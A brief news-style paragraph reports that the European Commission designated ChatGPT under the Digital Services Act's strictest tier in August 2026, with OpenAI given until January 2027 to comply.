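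OpenAI now faces closer supervision in Europe. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.
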